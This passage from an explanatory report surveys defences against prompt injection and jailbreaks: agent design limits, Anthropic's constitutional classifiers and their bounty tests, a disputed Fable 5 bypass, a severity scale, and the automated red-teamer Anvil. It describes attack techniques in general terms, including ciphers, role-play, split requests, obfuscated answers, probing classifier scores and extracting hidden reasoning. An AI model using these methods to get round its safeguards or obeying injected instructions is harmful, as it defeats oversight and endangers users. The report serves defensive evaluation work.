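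A language model has no such separation. It receives one sequence of text and predicts what comes next, whether a sentence came from the user or from a stranger's e-mail. Training, warnings and markers around untrusted text can make the model more likely to treat the two differently, but nothing enforces the distinction. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be.

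He prefers to describe the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a privileged program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Other confused deputies can be repaired, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". Developers should assume that an attacker may be able to use every tool the model can call, and limit those tools with safeguards that do not depend on a model. If the remaining risk is still too high, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

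OpenAI agrees with much of this. It wrote that firm guarantees are difficult and that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", comparing it to scams, which persist although people learn to recognise them. OpenAI and David C disagree about how far a developer may rely on a falling success rate. OpenAI is optimistic that a fast loop of attack and repair can keep reducing the real risk, and offers the agent to the public while the loop runs. David C warns that SQL injection became rare only after a decade of break-ins, and that similar break-ins could follow if companies add language models to most applications without designing for this weakness.

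*OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who accepts that red-teaming catches obvious failures but thinks it doesn't "change the underlying dynamic". He doubts that the benefits of agents justify the risk for ordinary users until there are clearer limits on what agents may do and whom they should obey.

By March 2026 OpenAI was itself recommending such limits. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu explain that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks people play on each other. One attack, reported by outside researchers in 2025, looked like a routine office email and worked in half of the tests. Filters that screen incoming text usually miss such attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie. Shadwell and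 Spânu compare the agent to a customer service worker who can grant refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so a computer system limits the refunds the worker can give.

ChatGPT has a similar safeguard called Safe Url, designed to detect when the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the information for approval or blocks the transfer. Shadwell and Spânu report that in most attacks they know of, the trained model refuses before this check is needed.

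### Limiting what an injected instruction can do

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, takes the idea of limits further. Suppose a customer asks the e-mail assistant to send Bob the minutes in Anna's latest message. One model, which receives only this request, writes a plan to open Anna's message, extract the minutes and send them to Bob. A second model, which has no tools, reads the message and extracts the minutes. Ordinary program code carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks every action against fixed rules.

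If Anna's message contains an instruction to forward a tax document, the instruction may mislead the second model, but that model cannot add a step to the plan. The design does not guarantee that the text the model extracts is accurate, so the instruction can still cause Bob to receive false minutes.

It must also be possible to write the plan in advance. This can't be done for a request to "deal with my e-mail", because the steps depend on the content of the messages. OpenAI advises Atlas users to avoid such broad requests because they give an attacker more opportunity. A later paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) describes several designs for different kinds of task. David C recommends both papers.

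He also cites a simpler rule from a discussion on X, under which a model that processes information from someone has its privileges reduced to that person's. An assistant that had read a stranger's message could do only what the stranger could do. This would prevent it from forwarding the tax document, but also from checking the calendar to offer the stranger a free afternoon. The Record reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

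### What each approach costs, and whether they compete

Repeated repair takes computing power and staff time, and the developer has to do it again for every new model. Users keep all the agent's functions, apart from any harmless requests it has learned to ignore, but they are exposed to the attacks that still work. Design limits take few resources to run once built. Their main drawback is that users lose functions or have to answer more confirmation requests. Adding a model to screen the incoming text also has drawbacks. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* argues that a small screening model will miss injections that the main model can decode, while one as powerful as the main model makes every request slower and more expensive.

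An example with invented figures shows how the two approaches combine. Suppose the e-mail assistant receives 1,000 injections a month, 4% succeed, and each success costs $500 on average. The monthly loss is then $20,000. A round of training that halves the success rate also halves the loss, to $10,000. Requiring confirmation before anything is sent to a new address might instead cut the average damage to $50 and the monthly loss to $2,000. Both measures together would reduce the loss to $1,000.

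If attackers then discover a new trick and the success rate returns to 4%, the company that only retrained its model loses $20,000 again. The company with both measures loses $2,000, because the trick does not remove the restriction. This holds only if the restriction covers every route to the harm, and the block on Atlas's purchase button did not.

So training the model to resist attacks and restricting the system around it are compatible as security measures, and the red team is useful to both. Its attacks can reveal a missing restriction, as Zenity's use of Rufus did. A restriction in program code stays in place when the company replaces the model, while a new model may need its resistance trained again. Repairs to the surrounding system are therefore the most likely to accumulate from round to round in a loop like OpenAI's.

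They do conflict over what the product may do. A company that sees the measured success rate of attacks fall will be tempted to let the agent read more, act for longer and ask for confirmation less often, which can cancel the security gain. Customers also want some actions that depend on what a stranger has written, such as paying a genuine invoice from a new supplier. A strict rule would block genuine and fraudulent invoices alike, and a confirmation request hands the decision back to the customer. If the company wants the assistant to handle such cases by itself, it has to rely on the model's judgement, which still needs further rounds of attack and repair.

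## Anthropic's misuse classifiers under outside attack, 2025 to summer 2026

OpenAI never published a series of success rates for Atlas, but Anthropic has published figures for successive versions of a different defence. Its classifiers stop its Claude models from helping people build weapons or, more recently, break into computers. The attackers are the users, so the threat is jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. Between early 2025 and the summer of 2026, bounty hunters, the public, two government institutes and researchers at Amazon all attacked these classifiers.

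### Turning written rules into training data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules naming categories of content to block or allow. Theirs blocks advice on purifying restricted chemicals, for example, and allows explanations of school chemistry. They use a version of Claude without safety training to write requests in every category and answers to them. They then translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and add attacks from an automated red team. They train the classifiers on this material and on a large collection of harmless text.

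This method lets a blue team respond to a new threat by adding a rule and generating examples, without first collecting real attacks. Rules about permitted content are also important, because a classifier trained only on examples of forbidden chemistry might learn to block all chemistry.

One classifier checks the request. Another checks Claude's answer as it appears, and after every token (a word or piece of a word) it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also cuts off more harmless answers.

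Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a person without expertise would need reliable, detailed answers at many steps to build such a weapon. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is only 0.6%. They give a similar illustrative calculation and note that it assumes the steps are independent and equally difficult. A jailbreak that works on one step may well work on related ones, which would raise the figure. Simon Willison, a software developer, regretted the choice of target because a jailbreak that gets answers to only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

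### A prototype that blocked almost half of all traffic

Anthropic invited 405 people to its bounty programme through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and 183 took an active part. They had about two months to find a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. Anthropic told them how the defence worked. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and therefore report the total as more than 3,000 hours. The estimate relies partly on participants' own reports of their time.

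Nobody got answers to all ten questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine of the 113 reports included such answers to more than six questions. When an answer needed equal detail, no report included answers to more than five.

One report had seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues reasonably do not count this against the classifier, but a real attacker would still have obtained the text. Many of the best-scoring attacks exploited the automated grader instead of the classifiers, either by turning the forbidden question into a more innocent one or by drawing out very long answers that earned points through their length.

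The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. People struggled to get past it in the test, but that is weak evidence about how well a filter would resist attack if it refused few enough requests to be practical.

For the revised version, the team added many permitted categories, varied the training examples further, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. They tested it on automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of these attacks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

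The drop from 44% to 0.38% exaggerates the improvement, because the revised version covered only chemical weapons. When the team applied the new method to the prototype's broader rules, the classifiers mistakenly blocked about 1.74% of traffic, which is still about one twenty-fifth of the prototype's refusal rate. People asking harmless chemistry questions were more likely to be blocked than these averages suggest.

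### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic opened the revised system to public attack from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 attackers, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions.

The system withstood attacks for five days. Over the next two days, four participants got through all eight questions, and one of them, a two-person team, used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another participant's method a borderline case. The most successful attackers used ciphers, role-play, prompt injections, and harmless words in place of revealing ones.

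The 4.4% success rate on ready-made attacks had not predicted this, just as replayed attacks had understated the weakness of Gemini 2.5.

The prototype had survived a similar number of hours, so Anthropic may have reduced refusals partly by accepting weaker protection, but the two tests differ in too many ways to confirm this. The challenge had more attackers and fewer questions, all on one topic, and its grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough.

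Anthropic notes that a criminal would get no such grades and would have to test an answer by following it. In a real product, the company could also update the classifiers during an attack and investigate users who repeatedly trigger them. During the challenge, it left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, so everyone attacked the same system. This makes the result easier to interpret, but it also means the challenge didn't test how quickly Anthropic could repair a break.

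### What government testers found with deeper access

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), had far better access than the public. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they attacked several versions of the classifiers, before and after release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The table summarises their findings.

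| What the testers found | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Prompt injections that misled the classifiers | Patched them |
| A universal jailbreak that encoded the conversation | Redesigned the structure of its safeguards |
| Ciphers and character substitutions | Improved the detection of disguised text |
| Harmful text split into innocent-looking parts | Improved the filters for this weakness |
| An automated attacker that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards |

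The redesign is the most ambitious of these repairs because Anthropic meant it to remove a whole class of weakness rather than block one jailbreak. But the company gave no success rates from these tests, so outsiders cannot judge how well any of the repairs generalised.

The testers received models with every level of protection, from none to full, so they could develop an attack against an unprotected model and then adapt it step by step to stronger defences. They also had documents on the design of the safeguards and on known weaknesses to guide their search.

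They could also see the classifiers' scores. Suppose a classifier blocks everything above 0.50, and two drafts of an attack score 0.95 and 0.60. An ordinary user learns only that both failed, while a tester who sees the scores knows which draft to develop. The automated search by Nasr and colleagues had the same advantage.

Anthropic also credits the length of the collaboration, which let the testers learn the system and find more complex weaknesses. If so, their skill carried over from one version to the next, as the flywheel claim requires. But the testers also gained more access as the partnership developed, so experience may explain only part of their success.

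### The next generation of classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a new design that responds to two classes of attack on the old one. Reconstruction attacks split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, which the model puts back together. Obfuscation attacks make the model disguise its answer so that it looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the request. Both work because the old system judged requests and answers separately.

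These attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but it scored 49% under one attack and 32% under another. Cunningham and colleagues find little reassurance in these drops, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce the model's capability less.

Anthropic replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This needed 50% more computing, so Anthropic used a small classifier to screen all exchanges and pass the suspicious ones, about 10% of the traffic, to a larger classifier. Many false alarms from the small classifier were acceptable because each led only to a check by the larger one.

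In the final version, a linear probe does the screening. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes while it writes, so it costs almost nothing. Because the probe judges every token, one odd reading could stop a harmless answer, and the team therefore trained it on averages over 16 tokens. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines the two:

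final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining them helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The team ran a bounty for each design. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attackers' queries | Serious jailbreaks per million queries | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Traffic refused |
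|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new classifiers add roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the first published version.

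The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the final system were no stronger than the old one, attackers would find an average of 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The team also changed some of the questions, the rewards and the model behind the classifiers between tests. The time needed to find a jailbreak did not clearly rise either. The old design's four universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours each, by the attackers' own reports, and the final system's one serious jailbreak took 30 hours.

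Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. However, the bounty for the two-stage version had also ended without a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and considerable effort. An unclaimed bounty is therefore poor evidence that no universal jailbreak exists.

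Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The drop is only about a third when compared with the old design in the table, which the team rebuilt for these tests. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less traffic than the final one.

Cunningham and colleagues also reused attacks from earlier rounds. They compared possible probes and classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers whose attacks had never entered the training data. This let them reject weak designs before paying for another bounty. They still consider regular attacks by people essential, because a team that relies on synthetic tests may fit its defence to a limited set of cases.

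### Claude Fable 5 and the bypass that Amazon reported

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier blocked a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. According to Anthropic's launch figures, reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions, and testers had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours.

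Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. The company calls this band of requests a safety margin, and made it much wider than for any earlier model. The margin helps against jailbreaks. Suppose, using invented scores, that a jailbreak lowers a harmful request's score from 70 out of 100 to 45. A classifier that blocks everything above 50 lets the request through, while one that blocks everything above 20 still stops it. The stricter classifier also blocks every harmless request that scores between 20 and 50.

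Users noticed the margin immediately. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, published by Understanding AI, describes asking Fable 5 what protein is and seeing the system hand the question to the older model. Anthropic soon fixed that case.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, three days after their release.

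#### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and concluded that the bypass was minor. Several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company described the behaviour as routine defensive work that fell within its safety margin.

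Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and believes she was the only outside expert to have read Amazon's paper, agreed. She reports that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to review the code, but the researchers obtained scripts for testing repairs through a different request and several manual steps. She thinks defenders need this kind of help and does not consider it a bypass.

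The administration took the problem more seriously. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, calls the source of the report highly credible. He says officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the government's thinking who saw a "lack of seriousness" in how Anthropic had released Fable. An official also told Axios that other companies' models did not raise the same concern because none exceeded the level of Mythos.

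The published evidence supports Anthropic's position on the harm this bypass did, but it does not settle the government's larger worry. Weaker models could be expected to find known or planted flaws, so the comparison mainly shows that the test was easy. Testing whether the technique also released the abilities that set Fable apart would require trying it on flaws that other models miss. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such abilities, but its post reports no test of that kind.

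#### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. Mythos 5 returned only for a set of US organisations.

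The 99% figure covers only one known technique, not adaptive attacks. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, considers both versions extremely strong.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. If the company was right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, the repair got the model back into use but did little else for security and made the product worse for programmers. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints within days about restricted coding tasks and blocked questions on basic biology.

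*Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows how much over-blocking can reduce a model's usefulness. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, but only 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Most users ask few graduate-level science questions, so they lose much less, but a chemist or biologist might lose a large part of the model's value.

Anthropic later narrowed the biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that it now blocks many fewer harmless requests than at launch, while clearly harmful and ambiguous ones still trigger it. If a team only moves a classifier's threshold, it can reduce over-blocking only by making the classifier less robust. A more accurate classifier can improve both, but training one takes time, and Anthropic had only two weeks in June.

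### Deciding which jailbreaks to repair first

During the dispute, Anthropic and the government had no common standard for judging how serious a jailbreak was, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output speeds up even experts |
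| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

In its more detailed draft, Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale:

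- CJS-0: none, or informational
- CJS-1: low
- CJS-2: medium
- CJS-3: high
- CJS-4: critical

Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that gives no capability gain is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a dangerous flaw in widely used software, or if no repair is possible soon.

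A blue team with twenty open findings can use the levels to decide where to start. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. For the least severe ones, a team can wait for a repair that doesn't block harmless work, or decide against a repair. The bypass that Amazon reported would probably have been rated CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence. An official who suspected that the technique could be used for more would have disputed the capability gain score, so the scale would have clarified the disagreement but not resolved it.

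Adding the scores can also rank jailbreaks in an odd order. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. A public, effortless jailbreak that barely helps an attacker might score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret one that gives experts dangerous new abilities, but takes great skill to use, might score 4 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 8. CHASE avoids a similar problem by multiplying its scores. Anthropic's reviewers could raise the secret jailbreak's level but could not lower the public one's.

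Techzine agrees that the Fable bypass was minor but doubts that the scale will spread. OpenAI was not among the named partners, Chinese developers have little reason to follow an American framework, and anyone can run open models without safeguards. The article also warns that Anthropic would gain an advantage from writing the rules for its competitors. The company has an interest in the outcome, since its scale supports its side of the June dispute.

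Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could find it, both the capability gain and the severity would have been high. If the same jailbreak did so today, the capability gain would be zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The finding would drop to CJS-0 even if the model and its safeguards had not changed.

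A blue team that uses the scale therefore has to rescore its open findings from time to time. Some will become harmless as public tools come to offer the same help, and repairing them would only add false positives. Others may become more serious when the company puts a more capable model behind the same classifiers, because a jailbreak that once gave access only to routine help could then give access to help no other tool provides. The team also needs to keep attacking the classifiers to find jailbreaks it hasn't scored. People can do this work alongside automated attackers such as Anvil, which developers use to compare and improve classifiers.

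## Anvil, an automated attacker used to compare and improve classifiers

In November 2026 Anthropic described Anvil, a system in which copies of Claude look for jailbreaks in the company's safeguards. The Chinese technology news outlet 智东西 gives the results in detail in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). Anvil is fast enough to attack each new version of a classifier before release, so Anthropic can measure whether a repair made it harder to break.

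### Why testing by people had become too slow

Outsiders can spend months attacking a released model, but its developer usually has only hours or days to test a new version before release. Anthropic had relied on contractors and bounties, but both found less as the classifiers improved. Testers had found one serious jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of work on the probe-based design of Cunningham and colleagues. In a later bounty on the biology classifiers, testers worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Two outside expert teams tested the cybersecurity safeguards of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 for over 225 hours and 42,000 requests, and found no universal jailbreak.

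A blue team can learn very little from such small counts. If a bounty yields one serious jailbreak on average, it will yield none about 37% of the time by chance, so finding none after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a February 2026 goal to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty hunters together. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of meeting the deadline of 1 January 2027. It wanted to prepare for attackers more sophisticated than bounty hunters, including large state-sponsored teams. The May version of the roadmap also listed such red-teaming among the goals Anthropic mostly expected to have met by the time AI systems can do the work of large research teams. Anthropic considered such systems plausible as soon as early 2027. It counts the February goal as completed on 6 October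 2026.

### How Anvil searches

Anvil grew out of an earlier Anthropic system called Investigator Agent. Anvil starts many separate Claude sessions, which attack the target model and its classifiers in parallel. Researchers can suggest a starting strategy, such as spreading a request over several turns or writing it in another language. Each session reads the target's replies, changes its approach and tries again.

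According to 智东西, Anvil relies mainly on Claude's existing ability to reason and plan. The attackers in Tava's experiments learned from a reward for success, and their attacks became less varied as they learned. Anvil's attacks may not lose variety for that reason, although many copies of one model can still share the same habits.

Anvil also has tools for probing the classifiers' scores and for exploring complex strategies. Anthropic's best earlier attacker lacked these tools, though it could return to an earlier point in a conversation and continue differently. With similar budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks and the earlier system completed 75. The tools seem to matter, since more than 84% of Anvil's sessions included at least five consecutive attempts to find out what the classifier would let through.

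### How Anvil compared with people

Anthropic compared Anvil with human testers in three areas.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counted | Severity of the best jailbreak | The protected model carries out every step of a simulated attack | A substantial leak of the model's private reasoning |
| People | Won 0 of 24 comparisons | 2 valid successes in 22 attempted combinations | First leak after about 102,200 requests |
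| Anvil | Won 23, tied 1 | Succeeded in all 24 combinations | First leak after 435 requests |

For the biology test, Anthropic used the eight questions from the bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026. It paired each question with each of three generations of its production classifiers, then compared Anvil's best jailbreak for each pair with the best human submission. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties lasted weeks or months.

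The 24 comparisons aren't fully independent, because a jailbreak for one generation of a classifier may also work on the next. They are closer to eight independent comparisons, but Anvil won almost all of them, which is still a clear advantage. Its jailbreaks were also more severe on average at the same number of requests, so it didn't win only by sending more requests. When Anthropic compared three universal jailbreaks from Anvil with the two best from people, Anvil's had higher average and maximum severity.

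#### The stricter definition of success in the cybersecurity tests

The cybersecurity tests measured whether an attacker could get a protected model to carry out a whole attack in a simulated environment without triggering the classifiers. Outside experts tried 22 of the 24 combinations of task and model and reported success in 11. 智东西 reports that Anthropic examined the records and found that in nine of those 11, the experts had used another model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run the attack code. Anthropic counted a success only if the protected model did every step itself, which lowers the experts' success rate from 50% to 9% of the combinations they tried.

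This definition suits a test of the classifier, because an attack that another model wrote doesn't show that the classifier failed. But a criminal could use both models. If the protected model supplied a step that the weaker one could not, the nine excluded attacks were dangerous too. To find out, researchers would have to run the weaker model alone on the same tasks. Anthropic's severity scale makes this comparison under "capability gain".

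Anvil met the stricter definition in every combination, and its first success in each took between half an hour and three and a half hours. It would have beaten the experts under either definition. It also completed two other sets of tasks, based on flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, that the experts had failed.

#### Hidden reasoning

The third area is the reasoning a Claude model writes before it answers. Anthropic hides this text, which competitors could use to train a copy of the model, and classifiers are meant to stop users from extracting it. The red team gave protected models problems in mathematics, science and programming, and tried to make them reveal their reasoning. Anthropic scored each leak by how complete it was, and counted it as substantial if the score exceeded a fixed threshold.

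Anvil needed 1/235 as many requests as the experts to get its first substantial leak, but that ratio overstates the difference in skill. The experts sent their 102,200 requests in just over 27 hours, or about one per second, so they must have scripted most of them. A scripted request takes almost no effort or thought, while Anvil bases each request on earlier replies. The time of a first success also depends heavily on luck.

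The number of target problems on which Anvil succeeded is a better guide. It had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 by the time it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak. The worst leaks that Anvil and the experts found were about equally severe, and Anthropic says Anvil's main advantages are efficiency and scale.

#### How far the comparison reaches

Anthropic built Anvil, chose the questions, judged the severity and decided that its own goal had been met. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) notes that the company presented no independent validation when it announced the biology result in October, and that the tests covered a specific set of safeguards. The February goal had named classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, but the announced comparison covers only biological weapons. The human attackers in that comparison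 were bounty hunters, not the state-sponsored teams Anthropic hoped to stay ahead of.

Anvil could see classifier scores and use a leading Claude model with its safeguards off, which ordinary users can't do. If the human testers couldn't either, some of the difference between their results and Anvil's reflects access rather than skill. That would make the comparison less fair, but it matters little for hardening, because a developer needs to find failures by any means it has.

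### Measuring whether a repair worked

When an attacker succeeds almost every time, the attack success rate may not show the blue team whether a repair helped. If Anvil breaks all 24 combinations both before and after a repair, the rate stays at 100% even if the second set of attacks was far harder to find, but cost to break can still show that difference.

The cybersecurity tests show this for safeguards as a whole. With the safeguards off, Anvil needed 100 to 1,000 messages for most tasks, because the tasks are difficult. With them on, it needed 1,000 to 10,000. The largest increase was 28-fold. For the hardest set of tasks, Anvil sent Opus 5 an average of about 2,800 messages per task. The safeguards made most of the attacks roughly ten times as long, and therefore easier to notice, but did not prevent them.

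Anthropic made a more detailed comparison with successive versions of the classifiers that protect hidden reasoning. It used three kinds of test. In the static test, the team replayed recorded attacks. In the dynamic test, Anvil adapted its attacks to each version. The live measure was the success rate of extraction in real requests to Anthropic's API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. 智东西 reports these results:

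| Measure | Model | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded attacks that the classifier missed | – | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests before half of Anvil's sessions succeeded | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Extraction success in live traffic | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

All three measures improved, but by very different amounts. The classifier missed almost 99% fewer of the recorded attacks. Anvil needed 3.4 times as many requests on Opus 5.5 and three times as many on Fable 5.1. In live traffic, extraction success fell by just over half on Opus 5 and to zero on Fable 5.1.

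#### Why the three measures differ

The static test repeats attacks that the blue team knows and may have trained on, so a miss rate of 0.4% shows only that the team's classifier catches nearly all of those known attacks.

Anvil can look for weaknesses that nobody has recorded, so its figures show a smaller improvement. If every request had the same small chance of success, a tripling of the requests needed would mean that this chance had fallen by two-thirds, which is useful but far from a 99% reduction. This is only a rough guide because Anvil learns from each reply, which makes later requests more likely to work. Still, the gap resembles the one for Gemini 2.5, which resisted most replayed attacks but remained vulnerable to new ones.

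Anthropic uses the point at which half of the sessions succeed. This measure is fairly stable because it doesn't depend on the first success, which can come early by luck, or on the last few sessions, which may never succeed. However, it describes a typical task rather than the easiest one. If a repair made most tasks ten times harder and left one as easy as before, the halfway figure would rise sharply, but an attacker could still extract reasoning on that one task.

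Many real attackers copy known techniques and give up quickly, so a repair against known attacks can lower the rate of extraction in live traffic more than it slows down Anvil. For example, Anthropic's count of extractions from Fable 5.1 in live traffic fell to zero, but Anvil still got substantial leaks in half of its sessions after 3,764 requests.

The reliability of the zero also depends on how many attempts Anthropic observed. If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. Like any rate measured in live use, the zero omits attacks that nobody noticed. Some attackers may also have moved to another company's model after the classifier began to stop them.

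The live figures for Opus come from Opus 5 and the Anvil figures from Opus 5.5, so they can't be compared directly. For Fable 5.1, the later protection was better on both measures, but the measures differ widely on how much protection remained to be added.

#### Why Anthropic does not credit Anvil alone

Anthropic describes the link between better results against Anvil and lower extraction in live traffic as a correlation, because it made other improvements to its defences during the same period. The mix of attackers may also have changed. If many people suddenly tried an old technique, the live success rate would fall without any repair.

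Anvil could have helped by finding failures for the blue team to repair, or by helping the team choose the best of several classifiers. To measure how much it helps with that choice, Anthropic could have one team choose a classifier using only replayed attacks, have another choose with Anvil's help, and then have a new attacker test both classifiers. To measure the effect on live traffic, Anthropic could introduce one change at a time and randomly assign users to the old or new version. Some users would then have the weaker safeguard for a while, which is easier to accept when the risk is leaked reasoning than when it is biological weapons.

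Comparing classifier versions also requires each one's false positive rate, because a version that blocked every request for an explanation would do very well on all three measures.

#### The library of 79 sessions

A full test with Anvil took about a day. Anthropic reduced this to three hours with a library of 79 sessions. Each session pairs a problem with a strategy that had already worked, so Anvil no longer has to rediscover the strategies in every test. The shorter test ranked the versions of the classifier in the same order as the full one.

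With a three-hour test, a team running one test after another could compare 56 versions in a week instead of seven. It could try a repair in the morning and abandon it by the afternoon. Seven-week bounties would allow about seven comparisons a year.

The library is good evidence for part of the flywheel claim, because the working strategies recorded in earlier rounds made later tests about eight times as fast. But the library helps Anthropic rank its classifiers, whereas Redwood's rewriting tool helped people find successful attacks. The speedup doesn't show that Anvil finds new types of failure faster than before.

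The library can also become misleading if the blue team relies on it too long. A classifier tuned to block these 79 combinations may rank first and still fail against a strategy outside the library. The order of past versions would then no longer predict the order of new ones. Anthropic can guard against this by regularly running the full search, adding new strategies to the library, and withholding some of them from the blue team.

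#### Cost to break as outsiders measure it

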